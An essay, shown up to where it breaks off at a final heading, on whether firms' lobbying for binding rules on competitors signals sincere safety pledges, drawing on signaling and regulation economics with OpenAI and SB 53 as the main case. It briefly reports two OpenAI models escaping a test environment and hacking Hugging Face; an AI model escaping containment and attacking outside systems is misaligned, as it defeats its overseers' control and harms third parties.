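# Whether lobbying for binding rules on competitors signals that a firm's own safety pledges are sincere

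## What does it mean for lobbying to be evidence that a pledge is sincere?

Companies whose products can do serious harm often publicly promise to limit the danger. Some also lobby governments to require the same precautions across their industry. The economics of signaling studies how people infer what they cannot see from what others choose to do. It can therefore be used to ask whether outsiders can learn anything about a company's promise from its lobbying.

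OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a recent case. In 2025 California lawmakers debated SB 53, a bill requiring large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company took a milder position in public. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, did not name the bill in his letter to the governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He asked the state to count developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The governor signed SB 53 that September. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter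 by requiring developers to monitor models for dangerous conduct during training and testing.

Some observers thought OpenAI's request was sincere, because a month earlier two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Others thought the established company was asking for rules whose costs it could bear but younger rivals could not, while getting credit for caution.

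A *safety pledge* is a firm's public promise to limit some danger from its products or operations, which no law requires it to keep. For example, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and set up security protocols, according to a California State Senate press release from the office of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. A *binding rule* is a legal requirement, backed by penalties, that applies to the firm and its competitors. SB 53 is a mild example, since lawmakers cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

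A firm is *sincere* if it would keep its pledge even when breaking it would be profitable and nobody could force it to comply. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, because those circumstances may never arise. Keeping a pledge while it is good for business is only weak evidence of sincerity. Any motive can make a firm sincere under this definition, including its leaders' convictions or fear of a staff revolt, and a sincere firm may well profit from its pledge most of the time.

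Once a rule with serious penalties is in force, sincere and insincere firms both comply, so their compliance no longer shows which ones are sincere. A firm's actions before the rule existed, including its lobbying, are better evidence.

### What a pledge can lack

Pledges fail for different reasons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments dating from 2023. It credited twelve with advancing safety research but only five with reporting safety evaluations. A missing report does not by itself show why a company failed to keep its promise. The company may never have meant to keep it, may have been unable to because rivals who skipped the work would have overtaken it, or may have lacked the competence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws part of this distinction in discussing trust, noting that one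 party may be unable to rely on another because of the other's strategic incentives or incompetence.

A pledge's sincerity depends on whether the firm is willing to keep it, which can be hard to distinguish from whether the firm is able to. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a firm that finds a promise merely expensive has an incentive to claim that competition made it impossible to keep.

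Still, competition can lead a firm to break a promise it meant. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a joint enterprise in which two partners each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chose low gets 8 and the other gets 5. If the partners are competing firms and effort is spending on safety, each firm gets one point more by choosing low effort, whatever the other does. Promises do not help, because each firm would like the other to believe that it will make the effort, whether or not it intends to, and neither has a reason to follow through.

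With a fine of 2 for low effort, shirking against a careful rival yields 6 instead of 8, and shirking against another shirker yields 4 instead of 6, so high effort is the better choice either way. Both firms end up with 7. A firm that wanted to be careful but could not afford to do so alone would lobby for that fine. A firm with no scruples might lobby for it too, because it also prefers 7 to the 6 it gets when both firms shirk without a fine.

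People inside the industry also make the argument from competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports the view of a Google DeepMind employee, one of 1,134 AI insiders who had asked Washington for a way to slow the race. Even after OpenAI paused some of its training, the employee still wanted government to step in, arguing that only the leaders are in a position to slow down.

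Lobbying is much weaker evidence of competence. When OpenAI's models got out of their test environment, its containment failed, whatever the company intended. Asking for a stricter law suggests at most that someone at a firm has noticed the problem, and does not show that its engineers can build a better test environment.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists call an action a *signal* when observers infer from it something about the actor that they cannot see directly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard model. An employer hires from two groups of workers, one worth 1 each to the employer and the other worth 2 each. Before hiring, the employer can see a worker's education but not which group the worker belongs to. In the model, education does not make workers more productive, but more productive workers find it easier. A quantity *y* of education costs them *y*/2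 in money and effort combined, and costs the less productive workers *y*.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *T*, and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who reaches the threshold ends up with 2 − *T*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education if *T* is above 1. An abler worker ends up with 2 − *T*/2, which is more than 1 if *T* is below 2. So for any threshold between 1 and 2, only the abler workers get the education, and the employer's guess about who is abler is correct. At *T* = 1.5, for example, an abler worker who reaches the threshold ends up with 1.25, while a less able one would end up with 0.5.

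A *costly signal*, as the term is used here, is an action that persuades because an insincere actor would lose more by taking it than a sincere one. If education were equally hard for more and less able workers, both groups would make the same choice, and an employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, discusses burning money, which is spending that costs every type of sender the same. An advertising campaign in favour of regulation is somewhat like this, since the television station charges sincere and insincere firms the same rate. Burned money can still be informative, as Sobel (2007) notes in discussing advertisements in *Signaling Games*, but then the types must differ in some other way, for instance in how much each gains from being believed. In the case of lobbying, the obvious candidate for what an insincere firm would lose more by giving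 up is the freedom to break its promise later.

Spence points out that the cost of a signal can depend on one kind of ability and not another, so the same diploma can be useful to one employer and useless to the next. Lobbying might likewise reveal something about a firm's will to keep its pledges but nothing about its competence to do so. Spence's job applicants also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so only the cost of education makes their signal credible. Companies that face the same legislators every year do build reputations, and being known for bad faith would hurt them in later dealings.

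*Cheap talk* is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and commits them to nothing. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin imagine a worker, Sally, whom a company will place in either a demanding job or an easy one. If a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can take her word. If the demanding job pays better and she would want it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company can learn nothing from her claim.

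*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case in between, where the speaker's and listener's interests only partly overlap. The speaker can then communicate coarse categories but not exact figures, and the listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

In a simple example, a regulator wants to estimate how safe a product is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The manufacturer knows the true figure. The regulator wants its guess to be as close as possible to that figure, while the manufacturer wants the guess to be as close as possible to 0.1 above it. Exact claims wouldn't be credible, because the manufacturer would inflate them and the regulator would discount them. But the manufacturer can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 0.3. The regulator then guesses 0.15 if told "below" and 0.65 if told "above".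 If the true figure is 0.25, the manufacturer would like the regulator to guess 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does better by truthfully saying "below". If the manufacturer instead wanted a guess 0.25 above the true figure, no dividing line would work, and the regulator could ignore whatever it said.

A bare safety pledge sits near that bad end. Farrell and Rabin suggest asking whether speakers would want their listeners to believe a message only if it were true. A firm wants customers, regulators and recruits to believe in its safety promises in any case. (They also remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory says they should, so a pledge is probably worth something.)

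*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that AI work is so complex that outsiders struggle to judge whether a commitment is credible. The paper proposes looking beyond explicit commitments, including at what organisations unintentionally reveal in the course of their business. Lobbying is part of that business, but it is not automatically better evidence than talk, because a company can say that it welcomes regulation in general, at some future date, without giving anything up.

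### Reading an action as evidence

In a *separating* outcome, sincere and insincere firms act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. In a *pooling* outcome they act alike, and the observer learns nothing. Spence's model can produce either. Suppose the two groups of workers are equally large, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone then gets the education, because after its cost the less able keep 1.1 and the abler keep 1.3, both more than 1. Education has become a fixed requirement for the job, and the employer can't infer ability from it. Similarly, a pledge that every firm in an industry has signed may reveal little about which firms are sincere.

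Most real cases fall somewhere between the two extremes, and for those one needs a measure of degree. Warranties are an everyday example. Suppose that used-car dealers offer a one-year warranty on 80% of their sound cars but on only 20% of their bad ones, because repairs to a bad car would eat up the profit. (The figures are invented.) The *likelihood ratio* of the warranty is 80 divided by 20, or 4: a sound car is four times as likely as a bad one to come with it. For a firm's pledge, the corresponding ratio is the probability of some action from a sincere firm, divided by its probability from an insincere one. The rule for using it is short:

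odds of sincerity after the action = odds before × likelihood ratio

A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be sound or bad should, on seeing the warranty, raise the odds that it is sound to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A more suspicious buyer, who starts at 1 to 4, should move only to even odds. A missing warranty is also evidence, because dealers withhold it from 20% of sound cars and 80% of bad ones. That ratio is one quarter, so the buyer who began at even odds should drop to 1 to 4. If custom obliged every dealer to offer a warranty on every car, the ratio would be 1 and seeing a warranty would not change the buyer's odds.

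The dealer in this story profits from offering the warranty, but the warranty is still evidence. Spence's educated workers also come out ahead, or they would not have gotten the education. So showing that a firm would profit from the rule it asks for is not enough to show that its pledge is empty. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, that the protections might also be needed, and that both could be true.

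Profit matters to the inference because it affects the bottom half of the ratio, the chance that an insincere firm would have done the same thing. In the example of the two firms and the fine for low effort, suppose that the rival will shirk unless the fine becomes law, and that one firm's campaign is enough to get it passed. A firm that would make the effort regardless gets 5 without the fine and 7 with it, a gain of 2. A firm that would shirk without the fine gets 6 without it and 7 with it, a gain of 1. If the campaign costs 0.5, both kinds of firm will run it, and an observer learns nothing from seeing it. If it costs 1.5, only the firm that meant to be careful will run it. Both kinds of firm gain from the fine in either case, so knowing that a firm gains doesn't tell an observer whether its campaign is informative. That depends on how much more likely a sincere firm is to run the campaign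 than an insincere one.

The same applies to OpenAI's request. The hacking of Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible whether or not it meant its pledges, which moves the ratio towards 1. But if OpenAI did mean them, the hacking also gave it a new reason to want the law, which moves the ratio away from 1.

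## Why would a firm want its competitors regulated?

How often an insincere firm would lobby for a rule depends on what the firm would gain from it. Economists have studied what firms gain from regulation for more than fifty years, mostly in industries such as trucking, coal and chemicals, and most of the motives they have found have nothing to do with concern for the public. A firm may want to raise its competitors' costs, to get rules that its own industry will end up shaping, or to get a mild law in place of a harsh one. It may also be in a race that it can't leave unless its competitors do too.

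### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm often does better by raising a competitor's production costs than by undercutting its prices. Undercutting is expensive, and a large firm loses money faster than the small one it is trying to ruin. A competitor with higher costs cuts its output, which lets the firm raise its price or market share immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut rivals out while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

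The standard can pay even if complying with it costs the firm a good deal. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs either of them 10 a unit to make, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm chooses its output in response to the other's. A formula that Puller (2006) gives in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* then yields each firm's profit:

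profit = (100 − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost)² ÷ 9

A safety rule adds 10 to the firm's cost per unit and 30 to its rival's. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Rule costs the firm 10 a unit and the rival 30 | 53.3 | 1,111 | 178 |
| Rule costs each of them 10 a unit | 46.7 | 711 | 711 |

The unequal rule raises the price by 13.3, which more than covers the firm's extra unit cost of 10, and the firm also sells slightly more units. In this market, the firm gains whenever a rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. Equal cost increases hurt both firms here, but according to Salop and Scheffman, a whole industry can profit from them if newcomers can't easily enter, customers will keep buying at almost any price, and the rule raises the cost of the last unit more than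 the average cost.

The firm gains even more if it was already keeping a safety pledge. Suppose it had been spending the extra 10 a unit voluntarily while its rival spent nothing. Before the rule, it would earn 544 and the rival 1,111. The rule adds nothing to its costs and 30 a unit to the rival's, so its profit rises to 1,111, a gain of 567 instead of 211. A large commercial gain from a rule can therefore result from having kept the pledge.

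The aluminum company Alcoa was in roughly this position. According to Thomas Lyon in *Regulation* (2003), an Alcoa executive told a conference on sustainable business that the company had decided to testify in favor of mandatory climate legislation. The executive thought it especially important that the law credit past progress, and Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5% below their 1990 level.

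Raising competitors' costs helps a firm only if it can then charge more. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed that courts ask whether a firm's conduct significantly raises its competitors' costs and, if so, whether that lets the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. For instance, if foreign companies beyond a law's reach can serve the same customers, a firm that lobbied for the law may have raised its own costs without being able to raise its price.

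Krattenmaker and Salop wrote mainly about contracts with suppliers, but they put many abuses of government processes in the same category. They cite a 1961 case in which truckers accused railroads of conspiring to raise their costs by influencing state legislation. The Supreme Court sided with the railroads, and American antitrust law has mostly permitted such campaigns since, so an unscrupulous firm can run one with little antitrust risk.

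A rule can also impose a lump sum, such as an annual audit, instead of a cost on every unit. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory concentrated on costs that vary with output, but lump sums may matter more to an industry's leaders. A lump sum doesn't change prices as long as every firm stays in business. Under the unequal rule, the firm earned 1,111 and its rival earned 178. Suppose a further rule, which treats them equally on paper, requires each to pay 200 a year for audits. If both stayed, the firm would earn 911 and the rival would lose 22. So the rival leaves, and the firm, now a monopolist, earns 1,400 after paying for its audit.

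Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies are far better able than small innovators to bear the cost of proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit.

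Much of what AI safety rules require is a fixed cost. Testing a model before release and writing up the results costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Lawmakers can remove large companies' advantage by exempting small ones, and California partly did this by aiming SB 53 at large developers.

Puller lists several firms whose lobbying reflected their costs. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency standards. An executive at Maytag, a competitor, complained that Whirlpool's managers "believe government regulations can be used to their competitive advantage". In the 1980s Chrysler, which had already dropped much of its large-car range, favored a higher fuel-economy standard, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed the existing one. When DuPont, the leading producer of the ozone-depleting chemicals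 called CFCs, volunteered to stop making them, it was ahead in developing substitutes.

Firms also have an opposing incentive, which Puller calls the ratchet effect. Regulators who see that a precaution has become cheap may demand more of it, so a firm that gets good at safety invites stricter rules for itself. Analysts have accused carmakers of holding up emission standards for several years in the 1970s by delaying work on the technology. A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so it faces only the ratchet effect. A firm with competitors has to weigh that effect against the burden on its rivals, and it will ask for a stricter rule if it expects the rule to hurt them enough.

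### Capture, and coalitions with true believers

George Stigler argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article has become the standard reference for *regulatory capture*, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

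The usual explanation for regulatory capture is that the winners care more than the losers because each winner has more at stake. Suppose a rule would bring each of five companies $10 million a year and cost 100 million customers a dollar each. Customers would lose twice what the companies gain. But $10 million is enough for each company to justify hiring lobbyists, while hardly any customer would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save a dollar.

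The imbalance continues after a law passes. Laws on technical subjects leave the details to an agency, which needs expert help and gets much of it from the industry. A firm that asks for a new regulator may care less about the law than about the years of rule-writing that follow, when few outsiders are watching.

Stigler's claim is too strong as it stands. A fiftieth-anniversary essay on ProMarket, an economics site based at the University of Chicago, lists the overstatement first among the article's weaknesses. Peltzman takes the less absolute view that a regulation can on balance be good for health or safety and still protect established firms from competition. That leaves open whether a given firm lobbied for the health or safety benefits or for the protection.

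Bruce Yandle encountered a similar problem as executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named for two groups that support laws restricting the sale of alcohol. Baptists support them because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers because they gain customers when liquor stores are closed. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (*Quotation of the Day 5093*, 2025), Yandle wrote that industry and labor want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully built regulation can provide that protection while citizens believe the regulation serves only the public interest.

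Each group supplies something the other lacks. The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have money and a lasting interest in keeping it in place. The two groups don't have to meet or even like each other.

Lyon retells a case from the late 1970s that the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described in *Clean Coal, Dirty Air*. Power plants could cut sulfur pollution either by installing scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, or by burning low-sulfur coal from the western United States. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal joined with western environmentalists to get a requirement that every new coal-fired unit have scrubbers, whatever coal it burned. Low-sulfur coal then lost much of its cost advantage. The environmentalists may have been entirely sincere, but that was not evidence of the coal companies' sincerity.

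The same caution applies when respected safety advocates endorse a bill that a company also supports. Their endorsement is some evidence that the bill is good, but very little evidence about why the company wants it. Corporate safety campaigns are also harder to interpret than Yandle's story, because a company that asks for safety rules makes the Baptists' moral argument itself, which bootleggers don't usually do. The company may well employ both kinds of people, with researchers who fear an accident and executives who have noticed that the rule would hurt a smaller competitor.

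### Heading off a stricter law

*Forestalling* means adopting a voluntary standard, or backing a weak law, so that legislators don't pass a stricter one. Lyon, John Maxwell and Steven Hackett explained how this works in a 2000 article, "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare". Their argument depends on the fact that supporters have to spend time and money on political campaigns.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the citizens who want it, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. They campaign, because they would gain 6 overall. If the industry first volunteers precautions worth 7 to them, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so they don't campaign. The industry avoids the strict law, and the citizens are slightly better off, with 7 instead of 6. Lyon argues on similar grounds that the public is unlikely to be harmed, because activists who find the voluntary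 steps inadequate can still use the resources they saved to press for a law.

That reassurance depends on citizens knowing what the voluntary steps are worth. If precautions worth 2 appear to be worth 7, the industry avoids the law by doing little, and citizens end up 4 worse off than their campaign would have left them. This is a serious worry in a field as technical as AI.

Puller reports that Maxwell and colleagues found evidence in data on toxic chemical releases that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a later model in which a firm facing an active regulator regulates itself to preempt public rules, while activists start and prolong boycotts to make public rules more likely.

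In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary environmental programs reduce demand for stricter regulation. They ran separate experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Relatively modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The officials' response is perhaps the most worrying, since one might expect them to be harder to placate than voters. Malhotra's account for Stanford's business school (2019) adds that some research finds consumers sensitive to price and not very interested in corporate responsibility, so a firm's good works may be aimed mainly at politicians and activists.

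The effect is sometimes the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of how corporate practices affect support for laws that would make those practices compulsory. The paper's examples of such practices include sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Announced changes could increase public support for legislation, depending on people's political orientation. One explanation is that the announcement makes people notice a problem that needs regulating. A company that volunteers a precaution to head off a law therefore risks increasing support for that law.

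A firm that fears a harsh law can have a good reason to lobby for a mild one that forestalls it. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programs had the strongest forestalling effects when every company in an industry joined. One holdout can undermine the impression that the industry is handling the problem, and a mild law forces the holdouts to join.

A firm in the United States may also want federal regulation because a federal law can override, or *preempt*, state laws on the same subject. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 60% chance that several states will pass strict safety laws, which would cost it 40 in total, so its expected cost is 24. A weak federal law would cost it 10. If that law includes a clause preempting state laws, the firm saves 14 on average by getting it passed. If the clause is removed in negotiations, the firm could have to comply with both sets of rules, at an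 expected cost of up to 34, and would have been better off with no federal law. The firm can truthfully say that it supports binding federal safety standards, even though it is lobbying for them to get the preemption clause.

A firm can want federal law to preempt state law without acting in bad faith. Fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and some of that expense wouldn't make anyone safer. A strict federal law that overrode weaker state laws could even protect the public better. A firm that wants uniformity for its own sake will also dislike federal laws that set only a minimum and let states demand more. So the weakness of the federal rule matters at least as much as the preemption clause.

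### Escaping a race

A firm may also need a rule to stay careful, like the firm in Farrell and Rabin's joint enterprise that wanted a fine for low effort. That firm still earned 5 when its rival shirked, but in a harsher race it could lose money. Suppose two companies each choose between caution and haste. Rushed products fail more often, and an accident at one company frightens away customers of both, so the companies earn less when both are hasty than when both are cautious. But if only one company is hasty, it reaches the market first and takes most of it. The table gives invented annual profits, with the firm's first and its rival's second.

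| | Rival is cautious | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| Firm is hasty | 8, −2 | 3, 3 |

As in the earlier example, two companies that care only about profit both choose the careless option and end up with 3 each instead of 6.

When its rival is cautious, a sincere firm keeps its pledge even though breaking it would raise its yearly profit from 6 to 8. It can do this indefinitely because it still makes a profit. When its rival is hasty, keeping the pledge loses it 2 a year, and once its money runs out, even a sincere firm has to drop the pledge or close. A binding rule that made the rival cautious would turn that loss into a profit of 6, so the firm could go on keeping its pledge.

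A fine of more than 5 for haste makes caution the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. With a fine of only 3, each company's best choice depends on what it expects of its rival. If the rival is cautious, haste yields 5, less than the 6 from caution. If the rival is hasty, haste yields 0, which is better than losing 2 by being cautious. Both companies could therefore stay hasty and pay the fine, which would leave them worse off than with no rule. So a firm that lobbies because it wants to leave the race has a reason to ask for heavy penalties.

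Firms with no scruples can want such a rule too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) develops this idea for AI. In its model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The creator first brings the system up to some level of safety, and the specialist can then make it safer. Each pays for its own improvement, and in the paper's simplest example the cost is the square of that improvement. Customers pay an amount equal to the final level of safety, which the two companies share.

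The paper uses this example to compare no regulation with two sets of minimum standards. If the companies split the revenue equally, its formulas give the following results.

| | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
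| Minimum of 0.50 for the creator and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The strict standards double the system's safety and raise both companies' profits by a third. The companies could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the creator had done its part, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to the promised 1.00. The creator would then end up with less than if it had never agreed. The law works as a *commitment device* that lets each company rely on the other to do what both want. Laufer and colleagues show that in every game of this type, minimum standards slightly above what the companies would do anyway leave both better off, as long as both get some of the revenue. They conclude that rational developers might seek regulation, which could help explain why real companies call for it.

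The weak standard backfires because it applies to only one of the companies. The specialist must reach 0.49 or stay out of the market, so the creator can stop spending on safety and leave it all to the specialist. The final product is slightly less safe than it would have been without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every such game some weak standard for the specialist alone has this effect. A standard can't have this effect if it is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached by themselves.

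The creator earns 0.245 under the rule that makes the product less safe and 0.250 under the rule that makes it twice as safe, so it would lobby almost as hard for either. A developer that asks lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI instead of the underlying models may be asking for the kind of rule that makes the product less safe. If so, it would be shifting costs onto its customers, much as Salop and Scheffman's firm shifts them onto its rivals.

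The model can't establish what happens between competing AI labs, because its two companies are partners in one supply chain. This version also assumes that customers pay for safety, and all versions assume that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply.

### One press release, several motives

A company might publicly support strong national safety standards for its whole industry for several reasons. It may expect an annual audit to put a smaller competitor out of business. It may expect to help write the agency's rules, or fear a stricter law in California and want Congress to override it. Or it may have been losing customers to careless rivals and be close to giving up a safety pledge it would like to keep. It could truthfully make the same announcement in each case.

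In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% thought the two motives counted equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge.

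A firm that intends to break its safety pledge can still want its competitors regulated, whether to raise their costs, capture the regulator or forestall a stricter law. But only a firm that intends to keep its pledge can want regulation because it needs a rule in order to keep it. Any firm that calls for regulation therefore has an incentive to give that as its reason.

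## When does a call for regulation separate sincere firms from insincere ones?

A firm's stated reason for wanting regulation proves little. Outsiders can learn more by comparing what a sincere firm would gain from calling for regulation with what an insincere one would gain.

A small model helps with the comparison. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a model from the economic literature, and its numbers are invented. A firm has made a safety pledge and is deciding whether to back a binding rule on the same subject. Its gain from backing the rule is

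gain = *p*(*s* + *g* − *c*) + *R* − *k*

| | Meaning | Sincere firm | Insincere firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | How much the firm's support raises the chance that the rule passes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *s* | Value the firm puts on making the whole industry safer | 40 | 0 |
| *g* | Commercial gain from the rule's burden on rivals | 20 | 20 |
| *c* | Added cost of complying | 10 | 60 |
| *R* | Benefit to the firm's reputation | 3 | 3 |
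| *k* | Cost of lobbying and of angering allies | 2 | 2 |

The firm's *pivotality*, *p*, is how much its support raises the rule's chance of passing, so a value of 0.1 means an increase of ten percentage points. The firm gets *s* and *g* and incurs *c* only if the rule passes, so these three terms are weighted by *p*. It gets *R* and incurs *k* whether or not the rule passes.

The commercial gain *g* includes the higher prices a firm can charge when its rivals' costs rise. It also includes the benefit of committing everyone at once, which Laufer and colleagues describe as a reason purely selfish developers want a rule. Sincerity most directly affects the compliance cost *c*. A sincere firm is already doing most of what the rule requires, so it pays only for some paperwork and audits. An insincere firm was planning to break its pledge whenever that was profitable, and the rule would take away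 that option.

With these numbers, the sincere firm gains 0.1 × (40 + 20 − 10) + 3 − 2 = 6 by backing the rule. The insincere firm would get 0.1 × (0 + 20 − 60) + 3 − 2 = −3, so it keeps quiet. An observer who knows the numbers can therefore tell the two apart by whether they back the rule.

More generally, write *c*S for the sincere firm's compliance cost and *c*I for the insincere firm's. The two firms act differently when the cost of lobbying is too high for the insincere firm but not for the sincere one:

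*R* + *p*(*g* − *c*I) < *k* < *R* + *p*(*s* + *g* − *c*S)

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of this window, *p*(*s* + *c*I − *c*S). The width does not depend on *R* or *g*, which only move the window up or down.

| | Sincere firm's gain | Insincere firm's gain | Values of *k* that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6 | −3 | below 8 |
| Rule hurts rivals more (*g* = 80) | 12 | 3 | 5 to 14 |
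| Firm has little influence (*p* = 0.01) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 to 3.5 |

When *g* is 80, perhaps because the rule would cripple a competitor, the insincere firm also backs the rule, so its support looks the same as the sincere firm's. But suppose a firm had to give up 7 instead of 2 to back the rule, because doing so meant a public break with the industry's trade association. The sincere firm would still come out 7 ahead, while the insincere one would end up 2 behind. So the larger the commercial motive, the more a firm has to give up before outsiders can conclude much from its support.

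The sincere firm in the example also wants its whole industry to be safer, but a firm can be sincere about its own pledge without wanting that. If *s* is 0 for both firms, the sincere one still gains 2 and the insincere one still loses 3, because their compliance costs differ. Weak enforcement would remove that difference. An insincere firm that expected to keep breaking its pledge under the new law might put its compliance cost at only 10, and then both firms would gain 2.

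### Rules that are unlikely to pass

If a firm's support raises the chance of passage by only one percentage point, both firms gain from supporting the rule. The window narrows to 0.9 and closes as *p* approaches zero. The decision then depends only on *R* and *k*, which are the same for both firms, so support for the rule is close to cheap talk.

The oil company ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax. In 2021 a Greenpeace activist secretly recorded Keith McCoy, one of its senior lobbyists, discussing that position. According to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021), McCoy said that it gave the company a "talking point" and that a tax was "not going to happen". Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism site, reported that he also called the position an "advocacy tool". McCoy did say that Exxon would support a bill if someone put one forward,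 but that promise was easy to make because he expected nobody to do so. He was one lobbyist, and others at the company may have felt differently about the tax. Still, his description fits a firm that gets *R* while expecting never to pay *c*.

Political scientists have studied a similar effect in voters, who also know that their own choice will rarely decide the result. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue that people vote more according to their ethics and less according to their narrow interests as the chance of casting the deciding vote falls. Their experiments fit that account. In *Voters, dictators, and peons*, Kamenica and Egan Brad (2014) found no such effect in votes on redistribution. Money influenced their subjects just as much when a vote was unlikely to matter. Companies employ people to estimate whether their actions will change an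 outcome, so they probably respond to those odds more than voters do, but neither paper tested that.

### Reputation depends on what observers infer

So far, *R* has been a fixed number in the model. In reality, a firm gets credit for backing a rule only if observers take its support as evidence of sincerity. Suppose that half of all firms are sincere, and that *R* is 3 times the difference between the probability observers assign to a backer being sincere and the probability they assign to a non-backer being sincere. *R* then equals 3 only when observers are certain that every backer is sincere and no non-backer is.

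When *p* is 0.01, that certainty can't last, because insincere firms would back the rule too. If all of them did, observers would think a backer had only a 50% chance of being sincere. Even if observers were sure that any firm staying out was insincere, *R* would be 1.5 and an insincere firm would lose 0.9 by backing the rule, so some insincere firms would stop backing it.

In one possible equilibrium, all 40 sincere firms and 10 of the 40 insincere ones back the rule. A backer is then 80% likely to be sincere, *R* is 2.4, and an insincere firm exactly breaks even.

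Observers who think this through can therefore learn something even from support for a hopeless bill. But small differences between firms could make that inference unreliable. If lobbying cost the insincere firm 0.9 less than the sincere one, perhaps because it had a better-staffed office in Washington, both would have the same incentive to back the bill. When *p* is 0.1, the difference in lobbying costs would have to be 9 to have this effect. And if customers and journalists believe every announcement, *R* stays at 3 and all the insincere firms back the bill too.

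Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* studies this kind of problem in individuals. Rewards for good deeds, including a better public image, make others doubt why people do them. In their theory, people may act mainly to win honor or mainly to avoid stigma, depending on how others behave. A firm that asks for regulation may win honor if hardly any firm in its industry wants it. If nearly every firm says it welcomes regulation, saying so brings little honor, but refusing to could be embarrassing.

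### Why opposition can be more informative than support

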